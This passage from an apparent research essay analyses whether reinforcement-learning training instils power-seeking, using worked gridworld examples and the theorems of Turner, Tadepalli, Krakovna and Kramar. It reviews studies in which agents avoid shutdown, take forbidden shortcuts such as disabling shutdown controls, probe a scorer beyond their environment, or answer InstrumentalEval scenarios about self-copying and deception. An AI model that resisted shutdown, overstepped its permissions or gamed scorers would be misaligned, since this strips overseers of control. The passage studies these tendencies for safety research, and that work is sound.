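For environments without a finite diameter, Tarbouriech and colleagues offer a variant that stops trying to sample states that are too hard to reach. They acknowledge that states where the agent gets stuck could disrupt learning, but an action returning the agent to the start would let it cover many more states. Removing the time limit also makes it harder to ignore rarely visited states. In their example, an agent reaches its goal in H steps half the time, and otherwise reaches a state next to the goal after H + 1 steps. An explorer with H-step episodes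 could ignore that second state, but an agent that continues until it reaches the goal needs to know how to get there from that state.

In practice, an agent may also not know which door leads to the dead end. Suppose there are twenty similar doors, and each independently leads to a dead end with probability 0.1. The agent can try all twenty only if the first nineteen let it out again, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. It can follow the advice to enter D last only if something warns it beforehand which door is D, and exploration was supposed to provide that knowledge.

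Theorists have long recognised how much resets help. Kaufmann and colleagues recount that an early method from 1994 relied on a "restart button", which later researchers regarded as a limitation. Wang and colleagues consider a stronger aid, a simulator that the agent can query about any action in any state. They study environments without randomness in which only the value of the best policy is linear in the given features. Without the simulator, a reward-free explorer may need exponentially many episodes. With it, the agent can start from any state and doesn't have to find its way out again, and a polynomial number of queries is enough.

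### What the methods assume about later tasks

Each method prepares the agent for "any task" in a particular sense. The last column of the table is partly a judgement about where problems would first show up.

| Method | Assumption about later tasks | What goes wrong when real tasks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-free exploration | The worst reward function with values from 0 to 1 | A very large reward in a rare state goes unnoticed |
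| Exploration for a known class | Any reward function on the list | The records may be too thin for a task that isn't on it |
| Exploration with linear rewards | A weighted sum of the given features | The agent can't express what the task rewards |
| Empowerment | None stated, but every distinguishable outcome counts | The agent seeks choices that no task rewards |
| Mutual-information skills | The worst reward function, followed by idealised adaptation | No learned skill fits, and adapting takes much longer than the theory allows |
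| Forward-backward representations | Rewards that are linear in the learned features | Different tasks produce the same behaviour |

The first row depends on the limit on rewards. If even the best policy reaches a state only one time in a million, but that state gives a reward of ten million, then trying to reach it yields an average reward of 10. An explorer that treated the state as insignificant would have no useful records of how to reach it.

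Exploring for a worst-case guarantee can also waste episodes when most of the real tasks reward the same end state. If 97 per cent of later tasks give reward at D, an explorer that divides its episodes evenly among the four end states uses three quarters of them on states that matter for only 3 per cent of tasks. It will eventually be ready for D, but an explorer given the task weights could be ready much sooner.

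With learned features, failure is harder to notice because the agent still appears to act with purpose. Suppose A and C are equally common in the data and the network gives them the same backward vector. The agent then treats a reward of 1 at A and 0 at C as a reward of 1/2 at both, and it may go to either. If C instead carries a penalty of 1, the reward and penalty cancel out, and the agent has no reason to prefer A or avoid C. Similarly, if the features didn't record whether a backup existed, no later reward for keeping it could affect what the agent does.

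Before running the agent, a developer can check whether the learned features can express the task by using them to fit the intended reward as closely as possible and measuring the remaining error. A large error means that they can't. If the fit is good but the return is still low, the more likely causes are gaps in the data or a policy that doesn't use the features properly.

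## Working out what gradient descent reinforces

When the trainer announces the task, the best policy at the fork goes right on three tasks and left on the fourth, so it has no general preference for going right. A network can still learn that preference through gradient descent, because when a tendency helps on several tasks, they all reinforce it.

### Shared and separate pushes

Take the even mix of four tasks, announced in advance, and suppose the agent already plays perfectly once it has passed the fork. Its policy at the fork has five adjustable numbers. One of them, b, is a tendency to go right on every task. The other four are adjustments, one for each task, and aᵢ has an effect only when the trainer announces task i. On that task,

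probability of going right = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + aᵢ))

All five numbers start at 0, so at first the agent goes each way half the time. This is a worked example, not a measurement of a real network, and it assumes training takes very small steps along the exact average gradient.

REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, makes each action the agent took more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. While both moves are equally likely, an episode with a reward of 1 pushes b up by 1/2 if the agent went right and down by 1/2 if it went left, multiplied by the step size. An episode with no reward changes nothing. The agent earns a reward by going right in 3/8 of all episodes and by going left in 1/8, so the average push on b is

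(3/8) · (1/2) − (1/8) · (1/2) = 1/8

Only rewarded episodes of task A push the adjustment for task A. These make up 1/8 of all episodes, so the average push is 1/16. The average push is also 1/16 for B and C, and −1/16 for D.

On task D, the shared push of 1/8 outweighs the separate push of −1/16, so training at first makes the agent more likely to go right on the one task where going right always fails. The table continues the calculation.

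| Stage of training | Goes right on A, B or C | Goes right on D | Goes right on a new task whose adjustment is still 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Peak of the mistake on D | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| D back to even | 89% | 50% | 77% |
| D mostly learned | 96% | 10% | 82% |

As the agent becomes reliable on A, B and C, those tasks contribute less to the gradient because there is little left to improve. The errors on D then have more influence, and D's adjustment catches up. But b never falls in this example. Training corrects the mistake on D by adding an exception, and the general tendency to go right remains the default for tasks that have no exception yet.

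With more tasks, the separate pushes get weaker. If there are 100 tasks and 75 of them favour going right, the shared push is still 1/8, but the push on each separate adjustment is only 1/400. This is one way a broad mix of tasks could strengthen a default, but it depends on the network treating the tasks as unrelated. If the descriptions of all 25 tasks that reward D have something in common, one adjustment can serve all of them, and its push is 1/16 again.

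The early mistake on D also depends on the training method. Large networks usually train with an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. If all five numbers moved at the same speed, the shared tendency and D's adjustment would cancel at first, and the agent would stay at 50 per cent on D. It would still acquire a default, because b would still rise. The direction of the default depends on the task weights. In the mix with 70 per cent of the weight on D, the first push on b is −0.1, so the agent starts to tend left.

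How a real network treats an unfamiliar task depends on what the task resembles. If the task's description were close to D's, the network would apply some of the adjustment for D, as with the policies that show a habit only in familiar environments. The default in this example is also only a habit of turning right, not a general concept of keeping options open.

### Options pay only an agent that can use them

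So far the agent has played perfectly after the fork. Now suppose that when the reward is at A, B or C and the agent has gone right, it picks the correct end state with probability s. Always going right then earns 3s/4 on average and always going left still earns 1/4, so going right gains

(3s − 1)/4

The gain is 1/2 when s = 1, 1/8 when s = 1/2, and zero when s = 1/3. An agent that chooses at random among the three end states has s = 1/3, so having three options is worth no more to it than having one. Adding more options doesn't help, because with m end states on the right, one on the left and an even mix of tasks, the agent earns 1/(m + 1) whichever way it goes.

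If the right-hand route is also harder to travel, an unskilled agent does better on the left. Suppose the agent gets lost on half its trips to the right and otherwise chooses at random, so s = 1/6. Going right then loses 1/8 on average, and training pushes the shared tendency to the left.

The same formula applies to the unreliable sign at the junction. If the sign works with probability λ, then s = (1 + 2λ)/3. An unreliable sign therefore reduces the value of options in the same way as a clumsy agent.

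Training can change s as well as b, and each affects the other. The first shared push on b is (3s − 1)/16, which is zero for an agent that starts out choosing at random after the fork. The push appears once the agent starts to learn its way around the junction, which it can do only when it goes right. An agent that goes right in 5 per cent of episodes gets a tenth as much practice as one that goes right in half of them. If early failures have already taught it to go left, it may take a long time to learn that the options have become worth having.

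A developer can't tell from the task list alone how strongly training will reinforce keeping options open. On the same tasks, a stronger model could have good reason to keep money in reserve when a weak one has none, because the stronger model can turn the money into something its grader rewards. This reinforcement may also appear partway through a training run, even if the tasks don't change.

### Training that can be redirected

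*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the count of reward functions to agents that are not optimal. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces behaviour, whether that procedure is a planner or a whole training run. The relevant quantity is the probability that the agent ends up in one set of outcomes rather than another.

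A procedure is retargetable from a set X to a set Y if some reshuffling of its settings turns every setting that favours X into one that favours Y. This implies that, in every orbit, at least as many settings favour Y as favour X. The stronger version requires n reshufflings, each of which turns any setting that favours X into one that favours Y. The new settings must all be allowed, and no two may coincide. In every orbit, at least n times as many settings then favour Y as favour X.

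At the fork, we can take X to be D alone and Y to be A, B and C. If the four rewards are all different, swapping D's reward with that of A, B or C gives three reshufflings, so n = 3. This matches the earlier count, where 18 arrangements favour right and 6 favour left, a ratio of three to one.

The result also holds for agents that don't pick the best outcome. An agent that always chose the worst of the four end states would still go right in 18 of the 24 arrangements. More generally, any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes would go right three times as often as left. A procedure that goes left whatever the setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

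One of the paper's examples is an agent that picks a final outcome uniformly at random and then takes whatever moves lead there. This agent goes right at the fork three times in four, while an agent that picks each move at random goes right only half the time. An untrained network is more like the second agent, so the example doesn't imply that random behaviour preserves options, though it is easy to misread that way.

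Most settings can also rank X above Y, and most can rank Y above Z, without most ranking X above Z. Suppose three settings rank these outcomes in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of them rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X. A forecast with several steps, such as staying on, then acquiring money, then acquiring access, therefore needs a count of the settings in which the whole path holds, as well as a count for each step.

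### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to reinforcement learning using Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets in a temple full of traps. The game is notoriously hard for learning agents because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a reward at the end of the episode that adds a fixed amount for each type of item the player is holding, and ask whether a trained agent would leave the first room.

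How retargetable training is depends on the algorithm. DQN, a well-known method from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, whatever the rewards, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword. If it produced an agent that stayed in the first room with the key, the key's reward would have to be higher than the sword's, and swapping the two rewards would send the agent out for the sword. Go-Explore, which remembers how to get back to places it has found, can explore much more of the level, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable still.

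The example shows why exploration matters, but its result depends largely on the choice of rewards. Turner and Tadepalli assume that every item has a positive reward and that an agent in the other rooms can end up with both the sword and the key. An agent that learned this would leave under every such reward function, since the two items together are worth more than the key alone. If the items carried penalties, the agent would do best to hold nothing, which it could do without leaving.

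They speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can train agents for many different tasks. On this view, the agents of 2022 were unlikely to resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour, whatever the reward. This fits the calculation with s, where the same options gain value as the agent becomes more skilled.

The theorem establishes what follows if a procedure is retargetable, but the paper's analysis of agents trained on the game is only semi-formal. The paper analyses one simple learner in more detail. This learner tries the five possible first moves, with some random exploration, then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. It chooses one of the other four moves in at least four times as many settings as it chooses climbing down the ladder.

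However, that count is over moves, so if climbing down were the only way to survive, a procedure retargetable over moves would tend to choose death. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes. They also say the results don't apply, or aren't concerning, when the procedure isn't retargetable or the AI's aims match human interests.

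The main limit for a given training mix is the same as for the earlier theorems, because retargetability is about what the procedure would have produced with other rewards.

### Goals that the training data leave open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead keep the training reward fixed and consider the different goals the agent might have learned from it. They represent each goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the trainer used.

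A goal is training-compatible if, in every state that came up in training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward according to that goal. For example, in the game CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When testers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

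The theorem concerns a new state in which the agent can choose to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal, that training picked this goal uniformly at random from the compatible ones, and that no reward is negative. They also assume that the agent can't reach any training state from the new one. Shutting down pays its reward once. If the agent avoids shutdown, it may be able to reach a state that it can return to again and again, and the number of visits, with later ones discounted, is

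V = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · (probability that the agent is in that state at step t)

Suppose a state has V greater than 1 and the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice. Shutdown must then have a higher reward than that state. Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect the higher one more than once, so shutdown is no longer best. If n states have V above 1, each swap produces a different goal, and all are still compatible with training because they differ only in states the agent never saw. So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n don't, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

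The discount factor γ determines which states count. If the agent needs k steps to reach a state and can then stay there, a reward of 1 per step in that state gives a value of V = γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). In a long corridor where the agent can stop at any point, k is the number of steps to the stopping point.

| γ | Longest walk for which V is above 1 | Number of states that count (n) | Share of goals that avoid shutdown, at least |
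|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 22 steps | 22 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 459 steps | 459 | 99.8% |

The assumption about negative rewards matters too. If every state carries a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9, staying in a neighbouring state forever gives a return of −10 and shutting down gives −1, so the agent should shut down. A goal learned from training that penalized every step might be closer to this reward function.

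Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far these results and Turner and Tadepalli's bear on existential risk from AI. A random draw from the compatible goals would partly answer his objection to counting permutations, since each shuffled goal would be one that training could have produced. This answer depends on the assumption that the draw is uniform.

That assumption is hard to accept. The agent can't get back to any training state, so training places no restriction on rewards in the new situation, and the share of n/(n + 1) is the same whether the agent was trained on one task or a thousand. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that a broad mix of tasks instils the tendency. The CoinRun agent also did what had worked in the old levels, rather than behaving as if it had drawn arbitrary rewards for the new ones.

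The two ways of thinking about training can give opposite predictions. Suppose the agent from the fork enters a new building where going right shuts it down and going left leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any of them. With γ = 0.9, at least nine tenths of the training-compatible goals favour going left, but the policy in the last row of the first table would go right 82 per cent of the time.

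### Whether the agent learns to pursue reward

Turner later criticized the work that started this line of research. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his early post about the theorems on optimal policies. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do, and pointed to the work on retargetability as more realistic.

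He argues that reward is a tool for changing a network, and sums this up as "reward is not the optimization target". At the fork, for example, a reward of 1 determines how far the five numbers move after an episode, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. None of the five represents reward, and the trained policy chooses a direction without predicting reward. Turner and Tadepalli accordingly say in a footnote that reward changes how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward outside training. They do speculate that a highly capable agent may come to pursue internal goals, and that different reward functions would instil different ones.

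Turner made a similar objection to Krakovna in an online discussion of the theorem about shutdown. His example was a network trained to steer a mouse to cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Countless goals could be compatible with that training, including one that rewards only the bottom left square of new mazes, and most would have nothing to do with cheese. But in new mazes the network tended to go to the top right and look for cheese there. He argued that an assumption that gives this behavior so little probability is a poor basis for predicting what a trained agent will do.

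Krakovna agreed that learning a random compatible goal is a strong assumption that might not hold. She replied that the theorem is meant to show that an agent will probably avoid shutdown whatever its goal, not to predict which goal it will have. She also thought the motivations Turner described, which develop from whatever correlated with reward in training, would still lead to some power-seeking. Turner said he too expected agents with goals to converge on similar means, but that the theorem was not a valid argument for this.

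Turner has the stronger argument about the proof. Avoiding shutdown is likely if rewards for unseen states are drawn at random, but evidence from mazes and CoinRun suggests that agents instead carry over features of their training. His objection doesn't remove the reinforcement at the fork, though, because that doesn't depend on the agent having a goal. Outside training, we should expect the agent to repeat whatever used to keep its options open rather than search for whatever keeps them open now.

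It is less clear how far this holds for more capable agents, and commenters on a later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, raised several difficulties. Many algorithms estimate how each action affects the sum of future rewards, which makes them more consistent than REINFORCE at increasing it. Some systems, such as the board game program AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, also search through possible continuations before each move. One commenter argued that with enough search AlphaZero would correct any tendency to overvalue capturing pieces and simply play to win. Turner disagreed that this makes reward the target, because the program evaluates positions with a learned network. Another commenter thought that an agent that training has optimised for reward differs only in capability from one that tries to get reward, since a strong enough agent might learn how to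 find reward in new circumstances.

In the same discussion, someone asked Turner about training powerful systems for a very long time in rich environments that reward outcomes, until they learn to pursue outcomes in many circumstances. He answered that "you might well get agency", perhaps broad agency, though he did not think disaster would follow by default. He was sceptical about models trained mostly to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback. Long training on a broad mix of agentic tasks is closer to the case where he accepted that agency might emerge.

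### Where training starts and how far it can move

Gradient descent can reinforce only what the agent tries. Suppose the reward is at A, but at first the agent goes right in only 1 per cent of episodes and then chooses at random at the junction. It then earns a reward about once in 300 episodes. In 100 episodes it has a 28 per cent chance of earning any reward, and until it does, REINFORCE doesn't change the policy. A method that compares eight attempts at the same prompt has a similar problem, because at least one attempt succeeds only 2.6 per cent of the time.

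A language model begins reinforcement learning already favouring some choices, because it has learned from a large amount of text. If it already makes backups 99 per cent of the time, the push from a given advantage is about a twenty-fifth of what it would be if it started at 50 per cent. A developer who finds the habit after training should check how often the starting model made backups before attributing the habit to the training tasks.

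Some developers also penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model. A common penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. For a choice between two moves, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting odds of a move by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is how much more that move earns than the other. With the reward at A and perfect play after the fork, Δ for going right is 1. If the starting model goes right 1 per cent of the time, the best policy does so 7 per cent of the time with β = 0.5, 60 per cent with β = 0.2 and over 99 per cent with β = 0.1. A strong penalty can therefore stop an initially rare strategy from becoming common, even after the agent has discovered that it works.

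The penalty is less effective against a default. If we add it to the example with five numbers, all starting at 0, and use β = 0.5, the trained agent goes right 88 per cent of the time on A, B and C and 12 per cent of the time on D. On a new task whose adjustment is still 0, it goes right 69 per cent of the time. With 100 tasks in the same proportions and separate adjustments, that figure is 73 per cent. Training has finished in both cases, so more of it wouldn't remove the default. The penalty limits the default by limiting how far the policy moves on the training tasks, but it doesn't apply to tasks that aren't in training.

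Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that the agent's behaviour in training is optimal for the goal it learned, but a policy that the penalty keeps close to its starting model may never become optimal for any simple goal. Krakovna said she had not meant the result to cover language models, and Turner agreed that it does not cover fine-tuning with such a penalty.

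## Testing whether a trained model keeps options open

To test the argument, we can train agents that differ only in their training mix, then give them choices where having more options earns no extra reward. An agent that still chooses the path with more options has learned a tendency that goes beyond its tasks. If agents trained on a hundred reward functions do this no more often than agents trained on one, the variety of training tasks isn't the cause.

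### Eight groups of agents

The fork is now a small gridworld, and every agent gets the same network and the same number of decisions there. Half the maps are mirror images with the junction on the left, so always turning right doesn't help. Each reward function gives the four end states different rewards between 0 and 1. In every list of functions, the end states have the same average reward, and each has the highest reward equally often. A longer list therefore adds variety without making the junction lead to the highest reward more often.

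Agents in group 1 train on 100 reward functions, see the rewards before they move, and do one task per episode. The table shows how often agents should choose the junction at new forks if the argument is right and what they learned carries over.

| Group | Difference in training | Expected share for the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (the reference group) | Above 75% |
| 2 | Four reward functions instead of 100 | Between groups 3 and 1 |
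| 3 | One reward function per agent | About 75% on average |
| 4 | As group 1, but the agent sees the rewards only after the fork | Close to 100% |
| 5 | As group 1, but the agent never sees the rewards | About 50% |
| 6 | As group 1, but with ten tasks per episode and a return to the start after each | Same as group 1 |
| 7 | As group 6, but the agent carries on from wherever it is | Close to 100% |
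| 8 | As group 7, but each action gets credit only for the current task | Same as group 6 |

A quarter of the agents in group 3 have a reward function that favours D, and the rest have one that favours A, B or C. If they repeat at a new fork whatever was rewarded in training, they will choose the junction about 75 per cent of the time. Mixing tasks has an effect of its own only if group 1 chooses it more often than that. In the earlier example with five adjustable numbers, the agent ended up going right 82 per cent of the time on an unfamiliar task, which is only 7 percentage points higher.

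In groups 7 and 8, passages lead back from A, B and C, but D has no exit. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and D has the highest reward on the first of ten tasks. Without discounting, an agent that goes to D earns about 0.8 on the first task and 0.5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 5.3. An agent that avoids D earns about 0.6 on the first task and 0.75 on each of the others, for a total of 7.35. Group 7 should therefore learn to avoid D, while group 8 never gets credit for the later tasks.

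Agents trained in the same way still differ by chance, so adding agents helps more than adding test episodes. If their shares have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 10 agents has a standard error of 6.7 points, about as large as the excess we are looking for. With 72 agents per group, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Eight groups of that size require 576 agents, which is realistic for a small gridworld but not for large language models.

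### Forks where extra options are worth nothing

At each new fork, one side leads only to an end state X, and the other leads to a junction with doors to X, Y and Z. X is equally far away on both sides, and the agent sees before it moves that X gives a reward of 1 and that Y and Z give 0. The best available reward is the same on both sides, so an agent that maximizes only its task reward has no reason to prefer the junction.

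Testers can then make the junction side longer. With γ = 0.99, ten extra steps reduce the value of the reward by about a tenth. An agent that still goes that way is giving up that much for doors it can't use, and the longest detour it accepts measures how strong the tendency is. In more complicated maps, it may be hard to see which side has more POWER, but *POWERplay*, a 2022 toolkit described in *The Veto Variable* (2026), measures POWER in reinforcement-learning environments.

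Several controls are necessary.

- All agents also practise in a room with two doors and the rewards on display. Otherwise agents in groups 4 and 5 might ignore the display at the new forks because they had never learned to read it.
- Some forks have three doors that open into the same room. An agent that prefers these is responding to the number of doors, not the number of end states.
- Some forks reveal the rewards only after the agent has chosen a side, so the junction really does pay. If an agent fails to go there, its indifference at the other forks tells us little.
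- Untrained networks take the same test, as do networks trained on rewards that have nothing to do with their actions. Any preference they show comes from the network or the maps.
- Some forks look nothing like the training maps, such as a harbour with channels and berths. A preference that survives this change is closer to a general concept of open options.
- Testers compare groups at the same level of skill, since a clumsy agent gains little from extra options, and they repeat the test throughout training.

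### What each result would mean

If the shares match the table and agents take detours to reach the junction, the argument is right about this environment. That includes its more worrying claim, that agents keep options open even where doing so doesn't help with their task.

If groups 4 and 7 instead show a strong preference while groups 1, 2 and 3 look alike, the cause would be late information and lasting consequences. A developer could then look for those features in a training mix without worrying much about how many tasks it has.

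The agents might also choose evenly at the new forks but go to the junction wherever doing so increases reward. They would then have learned when keeping options open helps, which would count against the claim that training on a broad mix of tasks produces a general tendency to do so. Training would still have reinforced going to the junction in the tasks where that increased reward.

The building where one way leads to shutdown and the other to nine rooms can test what the agents have learned. Suppose we make the way to shutdown a door like those at the junction and send in the 72 agents of one group. Training may pick compatible goals at random, an assumption that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also identifies in the work of Krakovna and Kramar. In that case, we would expect about 65 or more of the agents to head for the rooms. If they instead have a habit of heading for places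 that look like the junction, most should take the door.

### Agents that went on collecting keys and shields

Researchers have run parts of this test on small agents. The closest match to varying episode length is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which give no reward but destroy a monster on contact. Shields are useful during the first 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, but later they are often worthless because the agent has destroyed all the monsters.

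Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of different lengths and tested them all on 200 steps. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

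In this experiment, longer episodes removed the habit of hoarding. They leave more time for a resource to become useful, which could encourage hoarding, but they also let the agent experience having more of the resource than it needs. Testers who vary episode length should therefore record which situations the agents met. The experiment used only one reward function, so it doesn't show how adding more would affect hoarding.

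*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) also describes a mistake the agent made in the keys-and-chests experiment. The screen displays the keys the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. It seems to have learned something about how keys look. A model could similarly learn to favor the look of many doors, so a test of whether it keeps options open needs to include the case where all the doors lead to one room.

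In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the task and varied how often training levels had surplus keys. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and surplus levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. When they drew levels at random from a fixed mix, agents collected too many keys unless about 10 per cent or more of the training levels had the surplus. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, separating the cheese from the dish in 1 per cent of levels was enough to stop the mouse heading for the dish.

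They also prove why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and following the wrong goal lowers the return in only a share α of training levels. An agent that follows the wrong goal then loses at most α in average return. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return, and α is no greater than ε, the agent may learn the wrong goal.

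At the original fork, a quarter of the tasks in the even mix reward reaching D. An agent that sees its task and still always goes right loses 0.25 on average, so training should teach it the exception unless training stops very early. Hoarding surplus resources can lower the average return much less, because the loss can be both small and infrequent. If hoarding loses 0.05 in a tenth of the tasks, it lowers the average return by only 0.005, and the habit could easily survive.

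The training objective also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary favour levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return, which usually removed the wrong goal at lower values of α. With keys and chests, however, the most flexible adversary did worse than training on random levels when it had to estimate the best possible return from earlier attempts. A fuller test could add a group trained on an adversarial objective like this one, to see whether averaging over tasks is part of the cause.

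An older experiment used a much wider variety of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D space of generated worlds and multiplayer games, with a task mix that changed in response to the agents' behaviour. The agents showed broad ability on tasks held out of training, but this result doesn't show whether they kept useless options open.

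### What language-model agents do with a useless shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven office-like jobs at a computer terminal. Each job has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. Programs check what the model changed in the environment, so the main score doesn't depend on how the model explains itself.

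The test has eight versions of each job to isolate particular influences. Across 1,680 runs, the models took the shortcut 86 times (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. When the official procedure was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models used it in 4 of 210 runs. Blocking the official procedure raised this to 37. Telling the models that the job was critical made no difference.

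The most useful comparison here is between two versions that permit the shortcut, which helps with the job in only one of them. The reported differences imply that the models took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in only 1 when it didn't. This is good evidence that these models don't have a strong, indiscriminate habit of acquiring resources.

However, the jobs are short and no later task follows, so an agent has little reason to keep anything for later. A useless shortcut may also take some effort, whereas the fork can offer extra options without extra effort. Because the ten models differ in far more than their training mix, we can't isolate the effect of task variety by comparing them.

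Evidence from outside planned experiments points the same way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI agents that had gone beyond their test environment in July 2026. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary from a co-investigator, also treats the scorer as central. This focus on the scorer suggests a motive tied to the current task rather than a general tendency to gather options.

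### Rated answers from Olmo 3

Other studies use ratings of a model's written answers. InstrumentalEval (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The tested model writes what it would do, and a second model grades the answer.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these scenarios to 16 checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. The checkpoints cover three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers; and RLVR. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged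 the same answers as a check.

| Checkpoint | Answers counted as instrumental | 95% interval | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The peak at step 200 is uncertain because it is the highest of many noisy readings, and the checkpoints on either side scored 34.2 and 38.2 per cent. The judges also agreed least at that step, 55.3 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 68.75 per cent over all 16 checkpoints. Agreement of 55.3 per cent is barely better than chance. GPT-4o counted 46 per cent of the answers as instrumental, so a second judge that assigned labels at random would agree with it between 46 and 54 per cent of the time,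 depending on how often it used each label.

The later decline is steadier, with every checkpoint from step 350 onwards scoring lower than the one before. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLVR, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started. For two tests of the fall in scores, the abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. A two-sided sign test on the 16 scenarios that changed gives about 0.02, so the discrepancy doesn't alter the conclusion much.

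The average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224, while the share of answers above the 0.5 threshold fell by more than half. Much of the apparent drop may therefore come from answers that moved to just below the threshold.

The 32-billion-parameter version's rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5 per cent (interval 25.0–46.1) after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4 per cent (13.2–32.9) at the end of training. The reported p-values are 0.034 and 0.029. The model stopped giving instrumental answers in 17 scenarios and started giving them in 7, and a sign test on those changes gives a p-value of about 0.06. Alparslan and colleagues tested only these two checkpoints, so we don't know whether the larger model also had an early rise.

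Another concern is the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, because a model that reasons first can reach it before saying what it would do. If later checkpoints reasoned longer, more of their answers would have been cut off, which could lower the rate even if the model's tendencies had not changed.

### Why rated text is weak evidence about actions

It takes no effort for a model to write that it would secure more access. An agent that wants extra options at a fork may have to take a longer route, and in a real job it has to find the resource and use a tool to get it. The wording of some scenarios also encourages the answer being tested for. In one, the model is asked to describe its plan, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

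*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) shows how easily a prompt's wording changes the result. It used the same 76 scenarios but added a short instruction telling the model either to protect its ability to finish the job or to be transparent and accept being overridden. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 81.69 per cent of answers counted as instrumental under the first instruction and 2.82 per cent under the second. That 79-point gap is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest Olmo 3 checkpoints. Even the pretrained version of the Qwen3 model reached 60 per cent under the first instruction, so a model can produce such text before any reinforcement learning.

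The Olmo 3 study would be a poor test of the argument even if its ratings were perfect. Its RLVR tasks are mostly short and checkable and offer few choices that permanently close off options, so the argument doesn't imply that they would reinforce keeping options open. A falling rate therefore doesn't refute the argument, nor does the early rise confirm it, particularly since the largest share of that rise came during DPO, before RLVR began. Alparslan and colleagues similarly note that correctness on a maths or coding task gives little direct incentive to acquire resources.

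The released checkpoints could still support a better experiment. Researchers could take the model from just before RLVR and train several copies on the same tools and files. Some copies would train on tasks where deleted work or spent money affects a later request, and the others would train on the same tasks with everything restored between requests. The researchers would then give the copies and the starting model jobs where a spare backup or an extra access right has no use, and compare how often each acquired one.
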